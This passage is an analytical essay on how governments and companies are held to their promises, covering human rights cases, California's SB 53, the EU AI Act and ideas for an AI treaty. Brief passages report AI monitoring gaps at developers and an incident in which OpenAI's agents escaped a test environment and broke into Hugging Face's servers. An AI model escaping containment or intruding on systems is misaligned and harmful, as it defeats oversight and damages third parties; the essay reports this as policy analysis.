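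Campaigners depend on evaluators with inside access to find breaches that outsiders can't see. The best known is METR, an independent nonprofit that tests AI models. In October 2026 it published a review of Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of causing catastrophic harm by acting against their developers' intentions. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do such harm. But it called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and said that examples left out of the public version, and so unavailable to campaigners, suggested that monitoring was weaker than the published evidence implied.

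The same month, METR reported that OpenAI had not been monitoring some of its training runs when METR's testers arrived. OpenAI has since extended monitoring to every such run involving its strongest models. Outside review can therefore change what a company does, but both companies had agreed to give METR access, which a company acting in bad faith could refuse.

Company staff know more than any visitor, and a dispute at OpenAI shows the risks they may face. On 9 October 2026 the company said it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". OpenAI said an investigation had found that they broke clear policies on sensitive information (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). It also said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", and gave no further details.

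The researchers gave a different account in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups and in posts online. Korbak wrote that OpenAI said it fired him over how he had communicated with METR. OpenAI had brought in METR after its AI agents escaped a test environment in July and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Korbak said talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on OpenAI's commitments to keep AI systems open to monitoring, and the letter said he had removed sensitive details before sharing anything. He believed the company had fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

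The public evidence doesn't show which account is right. If the researchers did mishandle confidential material, OpenAI had an ordinary reason to dismiss them. But the researchers feared that the way the company communicated about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. That could happen under either account, since other employees can't easily tell which conversations with an evaluator might get them fired. In their letter, the three urged OpenAI to keep its promise to let outside safety monitors into the company, using their employer's own commitment against it as Orlov had done with his government's. They lost their jobs before they published the letter, so it can't have been the reason for their dismissal.

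Critics in China have far less room to use the government's promises against it. But some villagers have quoted the central government's laws and policies against local officials who ignore them, a tactic the political scientist Kevin O'Brien calls rightful resistance. This might work for AI safety if a city protected a local laboratory that was breaking national rules. Beijing has needed information about local violations before. In the campaign against air pollution that began in 2013, officials in Hebei and Shandong under-reported emissions and disabled monitoring equipment until the central government sent its own inspectors.

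Quoting the central government's promises against the central government itself can lead to prison. In December 2008 about 300 Chinese writers, lawyers and others signed Charter 08, modelled on Charter 77. They complained that the government had signed the UN human rights covenants and written human rights into its constitution, but had not put these commitments into practice. A court sentenced Liu Xiaobo, who helped lead the drafting, to 11 years for inciting subversion, and he died in custody in 2017.

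Exile groups can speak more freely than people inside China, and campaigners for Tibet publish lists of the human rights agreements that China has signed. They rely on refugees and relatives for news of what happens there. The equivalent witnesses for an AI promise would be engineers in Chinese laboratories, who would risk much more than their jobs by speaking out.

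## How national courts turn a promise into an order

Unlike campaigners, a judge can order a government to act. For this to work, a claimant needs a rule the judge may apply, standing (the right to bring that case), evidence of a breach, judges willing to rule against the government, and a government that obeys them. If she had an 80 percent chance of meeting each requirement, and the chances were independent, she would succeed about one time in three. In practice the requirements often fail together, because a government that picks compliant judges is usually good at hiding evidence too. Like campaigners, she does not have to prove that the government signed in bad faith.

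### Treaties without a statute

Incorporation makes a treaty part of the law that a country's own courts can apply. In Chile and the Netherlands, judges can apply a suitable treaty clause directly once the government has ratified and published the treaty. In Australia, India and the United Kingdom, parliament has to pass a statute first. The usual reason is that the executive ratifies treaties but only parliament makes law, so direct application would let ministers make law by signing treaties. Courts in the United States apply some treaties directly and others only after Congress has passed a law.

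Where a treaty needs a statute to take effect in national courts, an insincere government can ratify it for a foreign audience and never send parliament a bill. A treaty can also go unenforced where no statute is required. Chile ratified the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights in 1972, the year before Augusto Pinochet's coup, but the government did not publish it in the official gazette until April 1989. Until then, the courts treated it as having no force inside the country.

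Simmons found that common-law countries ratified human rights treaties more slowly, although in most of them a treaty needs a statute to take effect in domestic law, so ratifying should have carried less legal risk. One explanation is that their judges can still use a treaty that parliament never enacted.

Ah Hin Teoh, a Malaysian, had married an Australian with four children, and the couple had three more. In 1990 a court sentenced him to six years in prison for heroin offences, and the immigration department refused him residence because of his criminal record. Australia had ratified the Convention on the Rights of the Child in December 1990. The convention requires officials to treat a child's best interests as "a primary consideration", but Parliament had not made it part of Australian law.

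In *Minister of State for Immigration and Ethnic Affairs v Ah Hin Teoh* (1995), the High Court of Australia ruled for Teoh by four judges to one. Chief Justice Mason and Justice Deane wrote that ratification should not be dismissed as "a merely platitudinous or ineffectual act". In their view, the government had told the world and the Australian people, by ratifying the convention, that officials would follow it. This created a legitimate expectation, one that a person can reasonably hold because of what the government has said or done. Teoh did not need to have heard of the convention for this expectation to arise.

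The expectation entitled him only to a fair procedure. An official who planned to depart from the convention had to warn the family and hear their case, but could then deport him anyway. The two judges also said that ratification would create no expectation if a statute or the executive indicated otherwise. Roberts's commentary on the case, *Minister of State for Immigration and Ethnic Affairs v Ah Hin Teoh*, describes the government's reaction as swift and all-encompassing. Within weeks, two ministers used this exception by announcing that ratifying a treaty should not lead anyone to expect officials to follow it. An insincere signer can do the same, but it has to admit publicly that its ratification is no guide to its conduct.

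The High Court weakened the ruling in Teoh's case eight years later. Hieu Trung Lam, a refugee from Vietnam, faced deportation after a heroin conviction. Officials had told him they would contact the woman caring for his children, but they never did. In *Re Minister for Immigration and Multicultural Affairs; Ex parte Lam* (2003), the court dismissed his claim because she had already written to the department and the broken promise had not deprived him of a chance to argue his case. Two of the five judges went further and agreed with the dissenting judge in Teoh's case that there was no need for a doctrine of legitimate expectations at all. The earlier decision survives because neither side had asked the court to overrule it, but it would be unwise to rely on it in a new case.

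Australian judges also use treaties to interpret ambiguous statutes. They prefer the reading that fits the country's treaty obligations, at least if Parliament passed the statute after ratification or in anticipation of it. This method is harder for a government to block with a press release, but it works only if there is a statute to interpret.

### A court that filled the gap itself

India's Supreme Court went much further in *Vishaka v State of Rajasthan* (1997). In 1992 several men had raped Bhanwari Devi, a village worker who had tried to stop a child marriage as part of her job for the state. Women's groups asked the court to protect women at work, and India had no law on sexual harassment in the workplace.

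India had ratified the women's convention in 1993, but Parliament had not enacted it. The Supreme Court reasoned that judges could read a treaty into the constitution's guarantees of equality and dignity if the treaty was consistent with them and no domestic law conflicted with it. It cited the Teoh ruling and the government's commitment at the 1995 UN women's conference in Beijing to adopt a policy on women at work. It then wrote guidelines, binding until Parliament legislated, that required employers to define and forbid harassment and to set up complaints committees headed by women.

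The government had agreed to the guidelines through its solicitor general, so the case does not show that a court can impose a treaty on an unwilling signer. In 2012 the Supreme Court complained that many states and employers had not properly carried out the guidelines, and Parliament did not pass a statute until 2013.

The case is still a warning to governments that sign commitments lightly. The court relied partly on a vague conference promise, which created no legal duty, when it made law. It could do this because the constitution already contained rights that the treaty helped to explain. Few constitutions contain a right to safe AI, but a court might find one in a right to life, as Indian courts have done with clean air.

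### Chile's amnesty

In 1978 Pinochet's government granted an amnesty for crimes committed since the September 1973 coup, which covered the period of its worst killings. Chile's Supreme Court upheld the amnesty in 1990, after the return to elected government. In the following years some lower courts relied on treaties to set it aside, but the Supreme Court overruled them.

Chile's Supreme Court changed course in September 1998, in the case of Pedro Poblete Córdova, who had disappeared after his arrest in 1974. The judges relied on the Geneva Conventions, which protect prisoners in wartime and which Chile had ratified more than twenty years before the coup. The conventions applied only if there had been an armed conflict. The proof was the junta's own decree, issued the day after the coup, which declared a state of war so that military courts could impose wartime penalties. The court held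 that Chile could not claim the powers of a state at war while escaping the duties, and it reopened the investigation. In 2006 it used similar reasoning to reject the amnesty in a case about two killings at Choshuenco in 1973.

Some lawyers think this reasoning strained the conventions, whose strictest duties to prosecute apply to wars between states. The court's panels also disagreed about whether Chile had really been at war. But the junta had chosen its words for a short-term advantage and was poorly placed to disown them.

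The treaty and the decree had existed since 1973, so neither explains why the court changed its position in 1998. A 1997 reform had enlarged the Supreme Court and made judges retire at 75, which brought in new members. Public opinion was also shifting, even before Pinochet's arrest in London in October 1998. Enforcing the treaty required an independent court, which Chile did not have until 25 years after the coup. The claim survived the delay because the treaty was still in force and relatives of the missing had kept filing cases.

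### A ruling that Texas could ignore

A Texas court sentenced José Ernesto Medellín, a Mexican citizen, to death for his part in the murder of two teenage girls in Houston in 1993. The police had not told him that he could contact his consulate, as a treaty on consular relations required. Mexico sued the United States, and in 2004 the International Court of Justice ruled that American courts had to review the cases of Medellín and 50 other Mexicans. President George W. Bush told state courts to comply, but the Texas courts refused.

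In *Medellín v Texas* (2008), the US Supreme Court ruled for Texas by six votes to three. All the justices accepted that the International Court of Justice's ruling bound the United States internationally. But the UN Charter provides that each member "undertakes to comply" with that court's decisions, and the majority read this as a promise that the political branches would act later, not as an instruction to judges. It also held that the president could not order compliance by memorandum, because that would be making law without Congress. Texas executed Medellín that August.

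The US relied on the consular treaty to protect Americans arrested abroad, so it had not joined in bad faith. The claimant had a clear breach, a favourable judgment and the president's support, and lacked only a rule that a Texas judge had to apply. A government that wanted to sign an AI treaty could therefore largely avoid being held to it by choosing verbs like "undertakes".

### Why courts do better with some abuses than others

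Lupu's *Best Evidence* (2013) argues that courts may enforce some parts of a treaty but not others, because even independent judges can do little when admissible evidence is hard to produce or the case requires a high standard of proof. Consistent with this, Lupu found that ratifying the civil and political rights covenant improved respect for freedom of speech, association, assembly and religion, but not protection from abuses such as torture and killing.

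Police torture is usually harder to prove than a ministry's closure of a newspaper, which usually leaves a written order, a locked office and readers who notice. The witnesses to torture are mostly the torturers, the injuries may heal before a doctor sees them, and a criminal court needs proof beyond reasonable doubt.

Another possible explanation is that governments fight harder to keep using torture than to keep banning churches. If monitors became stricter about torture over time, as Fariss argues, torture could also have declined without the scores showing it. Lupu's account of the courts could still be right, because prosecutors do struggle to prove torture.

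Evidence of a hidden AI training run stays inside the company, much as evidence of torture stays inside a cell. A missing safety report is easy to notice, like the closure of a newspaper. If Lupu is right, courts will be fairly good at making developers publish documents but poor at checking whether the documents are true.

Lawmakers can make secret training runs easier to prove. They could require developers to keep training logs, let auditors inspect them, and make data centres report very large jobs. They can also lower the standard of proof by allowing civil claims. If an engineer's testimony and a data centre's electricity records left a judge 60 percent sure that a secret run had taken place, that would be enough to win a civil case but not a criminal one. Courts can shift the burden of proof too. In 1988 the Inter-American Court of Human Rights relied on circumstantial evidence to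 find Honduras responsible for a disappearance, partly because the state controlled the means of proving what had happened. Judges could treat a company that deleted its training logs in the same way.

### What a judge could apply to AI today

| Commitment | Can a judge apply it now? | Who can start a case? | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers' own safety frameworks, under California's SB 53 | Yes, since January 2026 | Only the state's Attorney General | $1 million per violation |
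| EU duties on general-purpose AI models | Yes, mainly when a company challenges a fine | The European Commission | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Council of Europe AI convention | No, because it is not in force | National law will decide | National law will decide |
| Summit declarations and US-China understandings | No | Nobody | None |

SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, gives company promises legal force, roughly as incorporation does for treaties. At the Seoul summit, companies volunteered to publish and follow safety frameworks. California now requires the largest developers to publish them, and the California Legislature's *Cal. Business and Professions Code § 22757.15* (2026) penalises a developer that "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework". The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier*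 (2026) compares the act with similar laws in New York and Illinois.

The act is also unusual because liability can depend on sincerity. It bars developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but excuses statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. An executive who published a framework without intending to follow it would lose that excuse if emails proved the lack of intent.

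The first public dispute about a framework arose within weeks. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that its framework required for models with high cybersecurity risk. OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if such a model could also work autonomously for long periods, and conceded that the wording was ambiguous. The group could not sue because only the Attorney General can seek the penalty, and he does not appear to have sued anyone under the act. Companies also write the rules they will have to follow, so they benefit from drafting them vaguely. The act's toughest duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, for which the maximum penalty of $1 million is less than 0.2 percent of a year's revenue.

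Evidence is also a weak point. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers in July 2026, California said the incident did not meet the threshold for mandatory reporting (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). The state will publish annual incident reports from January 2027, but the law firm ZwillGen notes that they will be anonymised and aggregated, so they will be of little use to anyone trying to prove a breach by one company.

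Whistleblowers on company staff can sue over retaliation under California's frontier AI law, but only for court orders and legal fees (Regulatory Oversight, *California Charts the Frontier With First Law Setting Reporting and Compliance Requirements*, 2025). Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed who qualifies for protection. The final text covers employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer in another role who noticed an undisclosed training run might not be protected. The law protects reports to the authorities and to certain people inside the company, but probably not conversations with an outside evaluator such as METR.

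California may strengthen SB 53. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, describe the law as a first step that trusts companies to manage risks and gives the state powers to check their claims. They want the state to develop better ways of testing those claims. Around the start of December, Attorney General Rob Bonta and a state senator introduced a bill to slow AI development. CBS News' *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails* (2026) describes the bill as setting "speed limits".

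The EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models have bound developers since August 2025, and the Commission has had the power to fine them since August 2026. Developers of the most powerful models must assess and reduce severe risks, report serious incidents and protect their models from theft. The Act is an EU regulation, so it applies without a national statute. The Commission can demand documents and access to the model itself, so it can get evidence more easily than a private claimant could. But a person who fears a dangerous model cannot make the Commission open a case, and the Commission has political reasons to be cautious with American companies.

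The Council of Europe convention is the closest of these to the human rights treaties, but it will probably be hard to use directly in court even after it takes effect. Its article on remedies requires each party to "adopt or maintain measures" that make remedies available, which is an instruction to governments. A US judge would probably treat it as the Supreme Court treated the UN Charter. In the EU, the convention will become part of EU law, but judges apply a treaty clause directly only if it is clear and unconditional.

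This was partly deliberate. *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (Hoxtell, 2025) found that US negotiators wanted high-level principles, and that the European Commission and many EU governments put broad participation ahead of an ambitious text. Civil society groups warned that without enforceable rights the treaty risked becoming a declaration of principles. Judges could still use the treaty to choose between two readings of a national AI law, as Australian judges do with unincorporated treaties.

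A company's pledge may also reach a court through consumer law, even if no statute covers the pledge itself. The US Federal Trade Commission has long treated a company that breaks its own privacy policy as deceiving its customers. It could make the same argument about a broken safety pledge, but it would need to show that the pledge mattered to customers.

### Suing over warnings

On 12 November 2026 four nonprofit groups, including Public Citizen, sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco, asking a judge to stop the companies from developing more advanced models. Their *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (Irreplaceable Education Fund and others, 2026) relies heavily on what company leaders have said. It quotes Sam Altman's 2015 remark that AI would probably lead to the end of the world, and an estimate by Anthropic's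 chief executive, Dario Amodei, of a roughly 25 percent chance that things go "really, really badly", and says that the defendants are "not wrong".

These are warnings, not promises, so the companies have not broken their word by building what they warned about. The quotations are evidence that the companies knew the risk, which removes ignorance as a defence but does not establish that the conduct is illegal. Bot Mutiny's blog post *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists practices that the plaintiffs call unlawful, including developing superintelligence and letting AI systems improve themselves. No statute forbids either by name, so the plaintiffs will have to persuade a judge that some existing law prohibits the practices anyway, or that they are unfair under California's broad standard.

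Standing may also be hard to establish, because private plaintiffs under this law must have lost money or property as a result of the practice. A 2023 California Supreme Court ruling may help the nonprofits. The court accepted that an association could meet this test by showing it had diverted staff time to counter a practice that threatened its mission. As of the day after the filing, no court had ruled and no defendant had responded.

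If the case succeeds, executives will have a reason to stop warning the public, but they can't as easily stop warning investors. Securities law requires a company to disclose material risks before it sells shares to the public, so leaving them out could bring a different lawsuit. The complaint also quotes Anthropic's amended filing for its planned share sale, which says that the whole insurance industry may be unable to cover the harm from a catastrophic AI incident.

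## How foreign and international courts reach leaders after they lose power or withdraw

A dictator who controls his country's judges has little to fear from them, but a treaty stays in force after the government that joined it has gone, and courts elsewhere may be able to apply it. National courts can try foreigners for some crimes committed abroad. The International Court of Justice can order a government to pay compensation but cannot jail anyone. The International Criminal Court, which opened in 2002 under a treaty called the Rome Statute, tries individuals.

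| State and treaty | Was the commitment sincere? | Who went to court? | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chile, torture convention, 1988 | Probably not | A Spanish judge, in 1998 | Closed; Augusto Pinochet died in 2006 without a conviction |
| Syria, torture convention, 2004 | Probably not | Canada and the Netherlands, in 2023 | No final judgment yet |
| Myanmar, Genocide Convention, 1956 | Apparently; the army broke it decades later | The Gambia, in 2019 | Judgment against Myanmar; compensation undecided |
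| Philippines, Rome Statute, 2011 | Apparently; a later president withdrew | The court's own prosecutor, from 2018 | Rodrigo Duterte on trial |

### Pinochet in London

Pinochet's government ratified the torture convention on 30 September 1988. Five days later he lost a referendum on whether he should stay in power. He gave up the presidency in March 1990 but commanded the army until March 1998, when he became a senator for life with immunity from prosecution in Chile. That autumn he travelled to London for back surgery. On 16 October British police arrested him at the clinic on a warrant from Baltasar Garzón, a Spanish judge investigating killings and torture under Pinochet's rule.

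The House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, ruled against Pinochet in November 1998. It set that decision aside because one of the judges had links to Amnesty International, which had taken part in the case. After a rehearing, a new panel of seven decided by six votes to one in *Ex Parte Pinochet* (1999) that he had no immunity from extradition for torture.

A serving head of state is fully immune from foreign criminal courts. A former one keeps immunity only for official acts, and Pinochet's lawyers argued that whatever his security services had done was official. The six judges rejected this for differing reasons, but most relied on the torture convention. It defines torture as something that officials do, order or tolerate, and it obliges each party to extradite suspects found on its territory or consider prosecuting them. If official acts of torture were immune, that duty would be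 pointless because hardly anyone could be tried abroad. By ratifying the convention, Chile had therefore accepted that its former officials could lose their immunity. Lord Goff dissented because he thought a state could give up immunity only by saying so, and the convention doesn't mention it. Chile's elected government also argued for immunity, so the case went ahead against the wishes of the state whose promise it relied on.

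Most of the case against Pinochet failed because of when the alleged crimes took place. Extradition required that the conduct be a crime in both countries, and the House of Lords decided that it must have been a crime in England when it happened, not merely when Spain made its request. Torture committed abroad became an English crime only on 29 September 1988, and most of the allegations concerned the 1970s. The leading opinion also held that Pinochet lost his immunity on 8 December 1988, when the UK joined Spain and Chile in the Convention against Torture. That left only the last fifteen months of his sixteen and a half years in power.

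Garzón sent details of more cases from those months, and in October 1999 a London magistrate approved Pinochet's extradition on 34 charges of torture and one of conspiracy. But doctors who examined him for the British government reported that he was too ill to stand trial. The home secretary, Jack Straw, released him in March 2000, after 503 days in custody. At Santiago airport he got up from his wheelchair and walked to greet his supporters.

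Chileans had filed dozens of criminal complaints against Augusto Pinochet by August 2000, when Chile's Supreme Court stripped him of his immunity as a senator. Judge Juan Guzmán then charged him over the Caravan of Death, an army squad that had murdered prisoners in several towns in 1973. The courts suspended that case in 2001 because of Pinochet's dementia. Guzmán charged him again in 2004 over other crimes, but Pinochet died in December 2006 with several cases still open.

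The Chilean prosecutions mostly concerned crimes from long before 1988, so the convention did not apply to them. Chile's Supreme Court had also begun to set aside the amnesty a month before the arrest in London. The arrest probably still mattered, because the Chilean government had argued that Chile's courts should judge Pinochet, and that made it hard to shield him from them once he was home. This resembles the self-entrapment that campaigners try to create.

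### Syria and Myanmar before the International Court of Justice

Syria joined the torture convention in 2004 under Bashar al-Assad. The commitment was very probably insincere, because its security services were torturing prisoners when it joined and it kept in force a 1969 decree that shielded intelligence officers from prosecution. Syria opted out of Article 20, which lets a UN committee open inquiries into systematic torture. It could also have opted out of the jurisdiction clause in Article 30, as China and the United States had done, but did not. Perhaps officials thought an inquiry was more likely than a lawsuit, or cared little about the clause.

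Canada and the Netherlands sued Syria partly because other routes were closed. The International Criminal Court had no jurisdiction over Syria, which never ratified the Rome Statute, and in 2014 Russia and China vetoed a UN Security Council resolution referring the war to it. Article 30 of the Convention against Torture requires a state to try negotiation and then arbitration before it sues. Canada and the Netherlands met Syrian officials twice in Abu Dhabi, exchanged 66 diplomatic communications and formally asked for arbitration, according to Syria Direct's *Damascus absent as landmark torture case begins at World Court*. They filed their case in June 2023.

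In November 2023 the International Court of Justice ordered Syria to take all measures within its power to prevent torture, and to preserve the evidence. A year later, Human Rights Watch (2024) found that Syria had not complied. Assad fled to Moscow three weeks later, when rebels took Damascus. Syria's lawyer said he needed time to consult the new government, and the court moved the deadline for Syria's written defence to 5 October 2026 (*Canada and the Netherlands v. Syrian Arab Republic*, 2024).

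Syria's new government welcomed the case against Assad's government. But the duties belong to the state, so the court's order now binds officials who had no part in the promise. In a *Position Paper Issued by a Number of Syrian Civil Society Organizations* (2026), Syrians for Truth and Justice and other groups warned that torture was continuing in some prisons and that evidence from Assad's time was being destroyed or neglected. The groups also believe the case helped push Assad to criminalise torture in 2022, although his government never properly enforced that law. The timing is consistent with this, since the Dutch had announced their claim in 2020, but a government under heavy sanctions had other reasons to pass such a law.

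The International Court of Justice case cannot send Assad to prison. A Damascus court sentenced him to death in his absence in August 2026 and held that a former head of state has no immunity. By mid-November it had not published its reasons, so outsiders cannot check them (Abdulghany, *A Verdict with No Public Record*, 2026). Russia shelters Assad, but his subordinates are more exposed to prosecution. In June 2026 a Dutch court sentenced an interrogator to 26 years in prison (ABC News, *Syrian sentenced to 26 years in prison by Dutch court*, 2026). On 2 December Lebanon extradited the former general Bassam al-Hassan to France, where he is wanted over chemical attacks in 2013 (AFP, *Syrian ex-general accused over chemical weapons use held in France*, 2026).

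In Myanmar's case, the Genocide Convention had been in force for six decades. An elected government ratified it in 1956, and there is little sign that the government was insincere. It read the text carefully, and its reservations stated that foreign courts could not try genocide committed on its territory and that Article 8, on appeals to UN bodies, would not apply. It made no reservation to Article 9, which lets one party take another to the International Court of Justice.

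Myanmar's army attacked the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority, in 2017, and more than 700,000 people fled to Bangladesh. The Gambia, a small West African country unaffected by the violence, sued in November 2019 on behalf of the 57-member Organisation of Islamic Cooperation. Its justice minister, Abubacarr Tambadou, had prosecuted cases from the Rwandan genocide and visited the refugee camps. Myanmar objected that The Gambia had suffered no injury and that its own reservation to Article 8 of the Genocide Convention blocked the case. The court rejected these objections by 15 votes to one in July 2022, according to *The Concluding Stage of The Gambia v Myanmar Genocide Case* by the Global Centre for the Responsibility to Protect. It held that any party to the convention may sue because all parties have a common interest in preventing genocide.

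On 19 November 2026 the International Court of Justice ruled by nine votes to six that Myanmar had committed genocide, its first such finding against a state. It found that Myanmar's forces had killed about 10,000 Rohingya, according to ABC News in *In a landmark judgment, top UN court says Myanmar committed genocide* (2026). It ordered Myanmar to investigate and punish those responsible, let the refugees return, and pay compensation in an amount the judges will set later. Myanmar has two years to report on its progress, according to the UN's Independent Investigative Mechanism for Myanmar in *ICJ – The Gambia v. Myanmar*. The court also found that Myanmar had disobeyed its 2020 order to preserve evidence.

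Myanmar's government called the ruling unfair. The army seized power in a coup in 2021 and still dominates the government, so some of the people who would have to carry out the orders are the ones the orders are meant to punish. The court can report defiance to the UN Security Council, where China has long protected Myanmar. A jurisdiction clause was enough to get a judgment against a regime still in power, but the Rohingya may have to wait for a change of government to benefit from it.

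### Duterte's withdrawal

The Philippines ratified the Rome Statute in August 2011 under President Benigno Aquino, after the Senate approved it by 17 votes to one. The commitment was sincere, but Rodrigo Duterte, who became president in 2016, reneged on it. His police killed thousands of people in a campaign against drugs, and in February 2018 the International Criminal Court's prosecutor announced a preliminary examination. Five weeks later Duterte gave notice of withdrawal, which took effect a year after that, in March 2019.

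A state that leaves a treaty remains responsible for what it did as a party, but a court can hear the case only if it has jurisdiction. The Rome Statute lets the International Criminal Court continue with "any matter which was already under consideration" before a withdrawal takes effect. Duterte's lawyers argued that a preliminary examination didn't count as consideration, and that the judges had authorised a full investigation only in 2021, after the withdrawal. The judges rejected this argument. Had Duterte withdrawn the Philippines before the prosecutor began that examination, he might have escaped prosecution by the court. The withdrawal still helped him, because the charges cannot cover killings in the last three years and three months of his presidency.

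Duterte left office in 2022, and his successor, Ferdinand Marcos Jr., at first refused to help the court. Then the alliance between their families collapsed, and in March 2025 Philippine police arrested Duterte at Manila airport and put him on a plane to The Hague. Judges confirmed three counts of crimes against humanity in April 2026 (International Criminal Court, *Situation in the Philippines*, 2026) and found him fit to stand trial that September. He pleaded not guilty when the trial opened on 30 November (AFP, *Duterte pleads not guilty at start of blockbuster ICC trial*, 2026). The trial will probably last years, and Duterte is in his eighties and in poor health (Gulf News, *Ex-Philippines leader Duterte faces blockbuster ICC trial*, 2026), so he could die before any verdict, as Pinochet did.

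### Why most violators never see a courtroom

Famous cases make leaders seem more likely to face a foreign court than they are. Most of the states with the worst records of abuse had ratified the torture convention by 2002, yet very few of their leaders ever faced a foreign court under it. In the convention's first 36 years in force, through the end of 2023, states used its jurisdiction clause only twice to bring a case to the International Court of Justice. Belgium did so first, in 2009, to make Senegal prosecute or extradite Hissène Habré, the exiled former dictator of Chad. A special court in Senegal convicted him in 2016.

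Many governments have opted out of the clause, but the shortage of claimants is probably a bigger obstacle. A state that sues pays for years of litigation and spoils its relations with the defendant, usually on behalf of people who cannot vote in its elections. When The Gambia sued Myanmar, it had the backing of 56 other governments and no important trade with Myanmar to lose. In September 2024 Canada and its allies took steps towards suing Afghanistan at the court over the Taliban's treatment of women. They relied on the women's convention, which an earlier Afghan government had ratified in 2003. In *Two years ago, Canada and its allies moved to bring Afghanistan*, Ahmadi and Kersten (2026) were still asking what would follow.

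Losing power also doesn't guarantee that a leader will be tried. The International Criminal Court issued warrants for Sudan's president, Omar al-Bashir, in 2009 and 2010. The army overthrew him in 2019, but Sudan's new rulers kept him in their own custody for years. Whoever controls the suspect has to want him gone, as Marcos did, or be bound by law to hold him. Britain did not particularly want to hold Pinochet, but its police had a valid warrant and its courts were independent of the government.

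### Deterrence, or a reason to stay in power

If leaders expect a trial, they may commit fewer crimes. Hyeran Jo and Beth Simmons, in *Can the International Criminal Court Deter Atrocity?* (2016), studied countries with civil wars and found that governments under the court's jurisdiction deliberately killed fewer civilians. They also found signs that killings fell when the court became more active. A selection effect could explain part of the first result, since governments planning massacres have a good reason not to join the court, but it is harder to explain the second result this way.

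The prospect of trial might deter a leader from committing the crimes, but once he has committed them, it can prolong the war by making exile less attractive. Suppose a dictator has a 40 percent chance of defeating a revolt. He values keeping power at 100, safe exile at 60, and defeat or prison at 0. Fighting is worth 40 to him, so he leaves. But if exile has an even chance of ending in prison, it is worth only 30, so he fights.

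Daniel Krcmaric's *The Justice Dilemma* (2020) found that until 1998, the year of Pinochet's arrest, leaders responsible for atrocities went into exile about as often as other leaders. After that, they went into exile much less often. Charles Taylor of Liberia accepted asylum in Nigeria in 2003, but Nigeria gave him up in 2006 and an international court later sentenced him to 50 years. Other rulers could see that asylum might not protect them. Assad's flight to Russia is an exception, but it fits the theory because he could trust Russia to protect him.

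This also complicates Hollyer and Rosendorff's idea that a dictator signs the torture convention to show that he expects to stay in power. Signing makes losing office more dangerous for him, so it may also make him fight harder to keep it. If so, people living under an insincere signer could suffer more because the promise can be enforced, while people under future governments benefit from the example. Nobody has measured both effects well enough to say which is larger.

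### What an AI treaty would need

No current AI safety agreement between governments, including the Council of Europe's convention, has a clause giving a court jurisdiction, but courts can apply older treaties to some uses of AI. In 2019 Russian police arrested Nikolay Glukhin, who had carried a cardboard figure of a jailed protester on the Moscow metro, apparently after identifying him with facial recognition. The European Court of Human Rights ruled in July 2023 that Russia had violated his rights to privacy and free expression. Russia had ceased to be a party to the European Convention on Human Rights nearly ten months earlier, but it was still bound at the time of the arrest. By the time of the ruling, it had also passed a law against carrying out such judgments. Inside the EU, the Commission or another member state can sue a government in the EU's Court of Justice for failing to apply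 the AI Act, and the court can impose fines. Neither route covers a dangerous training run in the United States or China.

The cases against Myanmar and the Philippines suggest how to draft a better jurisdiction clause for an AI treaty. Any party should be able to sue without showing that the breach injured it, because a government that secretly trains a forbidden model endangers everyone before it harms anyone in particular. The court should also keep jurisdiction over everything a state did before its withdrawal took effect, even if no investigation had begun by then. Duterte's lawyers could contest jurisdiction only because the Rome Statute doesn't guarantee this.

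An AI clause would also need to work quickly. The Gambia waited seven years for its judgment, and by then any forbidden model would be obsolete or already copied. But the court issued its first order, to prevent further harm and preserve evidence, ten weeks after The Gambia filed. An AI treaty could let judges order a suspected training run to stop and its logs to be kept. Myanmar and Syria both disobeyed such orders, so inspectors or other governments would have to check compliance.

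To make officials personally liable, the treaty would have to define a crime, such as knowingly hiding a training run above an agreed limit. It should state explicitly that former leaders have no immunity for that crime, which would answer Lord Goff's objection. Each party should make it a crime at home on the day it joins, even when foreigners commit it abroad. Otherwise courts will have to drop charges over earlier acts, as they did in London. The prospect of prison could also have the effect Krcmaric describes, leading a minister who discovers that his government has broken the limit to conceal the breach instead of reporting it. Under competition law, the first member of a price-fixing cartel to confess can escape punishment, and an AI treaty could similarly reduce penalties for officials who report a breach early.

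The largest obstacle is that states can refuse the clause that gives the International Court of Justice jurisdiction over treaty disputes. China opted out of it in both the Genocide Convention and the Convention against Torture. No state can take the United States to the court under either treaty unless the United States specifically consents. Both governments would probably demand the same exemption from an AI treaty, and most companies building frontier models are in those two countries.

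## How rival governments use a promise against its signer

A rival government can respond to a broken promise without going to court. It can hold up another treaty, build the weapon both sides had given up, or embarrass the violator in front of its allies. It usually does so only if the breach hurts it.

Governments rarely police each other's human rights promises, because a police force that tortures its own citizens does little harm to other countries, while a public quarrel about it can lose them trade or military bases. Western diplomats did press Moscow on human rights at the Helsinki follow-up meetings, but their governments were already competing with it in other areas. A breach of an arms agreement, however, directly endangers the other parties. If one side secretly builds a missile defence, the other side's missiles lose much of their power to deter, so each side's intelligence services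 watch for such defences whatever any treaty requires.

### From suspicion to bargain

To use a promise against its signer, a rival has to detect the breach, accuse the signer, prove the charge to people whose opinion matters, and then retaliate or strike a bargain. The rival can fail at any of these steps. A satellite photo may show a building but not its purpose, and an accusation may expose the spy who supplied the evidence.

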